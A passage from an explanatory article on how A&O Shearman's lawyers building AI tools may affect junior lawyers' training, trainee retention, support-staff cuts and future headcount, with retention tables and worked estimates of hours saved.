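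The Minnesota trial provides better and less alarming evidence. Students who used AI early on did better later, even without it, but the trial was too short to test the kind of judgment Lord Sales had in mind.

Firms reply that juniors will learn faster. Edward Black, who leads technology strategy at Ropes & Gray, said AI summaries let associates consider the main points of hundreds of documents instead of only the few they would have had to read, which he thought made them mature sooner. But he also said that if an AI tool produced better work for the client than a human, "we're going to do it", according to Law360's *For Summer Associate AI, Ropes & Gray Rethinks The Cloud*. On that view, a firm would automate the work whether or not juniors learned from it.

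Harvey, which sells the software, likewise claims that automating routine tasks at A&O Shearman speeds up lawyers' professional development, but it gives no measure of that development.

Project Apollo, the contract-review tool Shoosmiths built with Microsoft, shows junior lawyers what it has changed in a contract and why. These explanations make it more useful to a learner than a corrected document alone, but reading them is still easier than producing a draft and having to defend it.

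### What they could learn by building

Bennetts told Ward-Brennan that a good lawyer and an "AI-augmented lawyer" need the same skills: critical thinking, creativity and attention to detail. Building the loan-agreement tool would exercise all three. A junior who marks 50 old agreements reads as many documents as the junior in Lord Sales's example. To write a test for an unusual consent clause, she also has to state what makes a clause usual, which she could avoid in an ordinary review. When the senior associate rejects her test, she learns what she misunderstood.

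This is a good argument, but the trials of legal AI described earlier tested people who used tools rather than people who built them. The argument also depends on how the practice divides the work.

If 30 of the practice's 100 lawyers are juniors and they do 70% of the building, as in the table above, they spend 3,780 hours a year on it, or 126 hours each. If each junior used to spend 900 hours a year on routine review and AI cuts that by 30%, each loses 270 hours of review. Building would replace less than half of those lost review hours, even if the juniors shared the work equally. If the practice gave the work to two full-time builders, the other juniors would get almost none of it.

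The next group of juniors may learn less than the first because they will inherit a finished tool and won't have to work out the tests from scratch. They would still learn something from correcting it, especially when the market changes.

Lord Sales suggested that some lawyers may need to do part of their training without AI. A practice could combine this training with the time it spends building AI tools. People need to produce the checked examples for testing a tool without using that tool, since its mistakes could otherwise end up in the test answers. Each new associate could mark 20 recent agreements by hand, then review the doubtful ones with a senior colleague. At two hours an agreement, this would take 40 hours, and the practice would get new test material every year.

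### Trainee numbers

The firm's most detailed published staffing data covers its trainees. Trainees in England are graduates who typically spend two years completing the training they need to qualify as solicitors. Twice a year the firm announces how many of those about to qualify will stay. The figures leave out junior lawyers it recruits elsewhere, such as in the United States.

The table combines figures from Legal Cheek's *A&O Shearman keeps 37 of 56 qualifying trainees*, Fontes's *A&O Shearman retains 37 of 54 qualifying trainees* (2025), and Legal Cheek's *A&O Shearman to keep 32 of 42 spring 2026 qualifying trainees* (2025) and *A&O Shearman posts 77% trainee retention rate* (2026). A dash marks a figure missing from the report.

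| Round | Qualifying | Applied to stay | Offered a job | Stayed | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 56 | 48 | 39 | 37 | 66% |
| Summer 2025 | 54 | 50 | 40 | 37 | 69% |
| Spring 2026 | 42 | 40 | 35 | 32 | 76% |
| Autumn 2026 | 44 | – | – | 34 | 77% |

Retention also reached 84% in a round between the first two. Legal Cheek attributes the swings largely to the merger, which combined the two firms' trainees. Before the merger, Allen & Overy offered 80 training places a year and Shearman & Sterling offered 12.

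Retention rates also depend on how many trainees apply to stay, and eight of the 56 in summer 2024 didn't. Of those who applied, the firm offered jobs to 81% in 2024, 80% in summer 2025 and 88% in spring 2026. It was therefore no less willing to hire its own trainees in spring 2026, when AI was in wide use, than just after the merger.

Other firms kept slightly more of their trainees. *Baker McKenzie, Clifford Chance and Macfarlanes among firms revealing autumn trainee retention* (Dimitrov, 2026) includes autumn 2026 results for nine other firms, which together kept 188 of 223 trainees, or 84%. A&O Shearman would have matched that rate by keeping three more people. Over both 2026 rounds, it kept 77%, compared with 79% at Clifford Chance, another magic circle firm.

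There is no sign in these figures that AI has reduced junior hiring at A&O Shearman, but a reduction would take years to appear in them. The trainees who qualified in autumn 2026 generally started in 2024, and large City firms usually offer places about two years before that. A decision now to recruit fewer trainees might not affect the number qualifying until around 2030.

### Partners and support staff

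The partnership shrank by about 30 in a year, by Szaniszlo's count in Legal Cheek. If the latest count includes all 57 promotions and outside hires, about 87 partners left that year. Higher pay at rival firms and the cut that followed the merger explain the departures better than AI does.

The firm linked some job losses among its support staff to technology. In May 2026 it cut about 20 jobs in finance, marketing and IT in London. A spokesperson told the Law Gazette that two years of investment in central business teams, technology and data had "created new roles and reshaped others". The spokesperson did not mention AI or say how many roles were new.

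Above the Law's *More Post-Merger Layoffs Come To A&O Shearman* (2026) described the cuts as a continuation of the firm's streamlining since the merger. Global Legal Post's *A&O Shearman cuts business services roles in London* linked them to law firms' growing investment in generative AI, and reported that no partners or fee-earners were understood to be affected. Both explanations are plausible, since merged firms have duplicate finance teams and software can do some finance work.

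Other firms have been cutting jobs too. The table adds details from Milmo's *Top law firm cuts back-office staff as it increases use of AI* (2025) and RollOnFriday's *100s face axe*.

| Firm | Date | Jobs cut | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshfields | September 2025 | Paralegals in Manchester | AI |
| Clifford Chance | November 2025 | About 50 support jobs in London | AI and lower demand, among others |
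| Baker McKenzie | February 2026 | An estimated 600–1,000 support jobs worldwide | Partly AI |
| A&O Shearman | May 2026 | About 20 support jobs in London | Investment in central teams, technology and data |

Of these cases, only the Freshfields cuts affected people who do legal work, namely paralegals, who assist lawyers with tasks such as document review. That makes them the closest parallel here to what A&O Shearman's tools might do to junior associates, though paralegals rarely go on to lead a firm's deals and are easier to lay off.

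Employers' stated reasons for job cuts are weak evidence of AI's role in them. A firm may blame new technology instead of weak demand, or may avoid mentioning AI so as not to frighten its remaining staff. The research company Gartner found that employers attributed less than 1% of job losses in 2025 to productivity gains from AI, according to Legal IT Insider's *Clifford Chance to cut around 10% of business services roles in London*. That finding covers far more than law firms, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect in law firms' support teams.

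Firms are also creating jobs that combine law and software. A legal engineer, for example, turns lawyers' methods into instructions and workflows that software can follow. Phoenix's job at Linklaters is similar. A&O Shearman will probably need more people like this to finish the tools its lawyers draft, but a few dozen such jobs wouldn't make up for a general fall in demand for associates.

### Whether lawyers are building their replacements

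LawFuel wrote that the firm's lawyers are building technology that could make "a good many of them unnecessary". Patrick Mischo, who runs the Luxembourg office, expects lawyers' judgment and client relationships to "matter more, not less", according to Chronicle.lu.

Both could be right. Suppose 20 of the 100 hours in the earlier loan review require judgment and the other 80 are spent reading and recording. If the tool removes 40 of those 80 hours, judgment rises from a fifth of the work to a third. Judgment then matters more, as Mischo says, but the review still requires only 20 hours of it, and the bank pays for 40 fewer hours of lawyers' time.

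If the tools save a quarter of the time on half of the work in the practice of 100 lawyers, client work falls from 180,000 hours to 157,500. Adding the 5,400 hours of building gives enough work for 90 or 91 people. The practice would need about 11% more client work to keep all 100 busy. One firm with much better tools might win that work from its competitors, but not every firm can gain work this way.

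The practice could shrink without dismissing anyone, by offering jobs to fewer trainees and not replacing associates who leave. This would probably affect juniors first, because they do most of the reading that the tool takes over.

Lord Sales expects something similar for the profession as a whole. He said the number of lawyers needed for the same amount of work "may fall sharply", while firms may have to spend more on training a smaller group to supervise AI. That would benefit the associates who are hired, but partners would have to give up more of their senior lawyers' time to teach people whose own work brings in less money.

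An associate who dislikes this prospect wouldn't gain much by refusing to build. Harvey already sells general legal tools, and LawFuel's *BigLaw's AI Arms Race* (2026) quotes Kirkland's chair, Jon Ballis, who wants to use the "collective intelligence of our institution" throughout the firm. If she helps, she will at least learn how the tool works and where it fails, which should make her more useful to the practice. The associates most at risk are those who neither build the tools nor have their own clients. In a practice where only two or three people build the tools, that could include most of the juniors.
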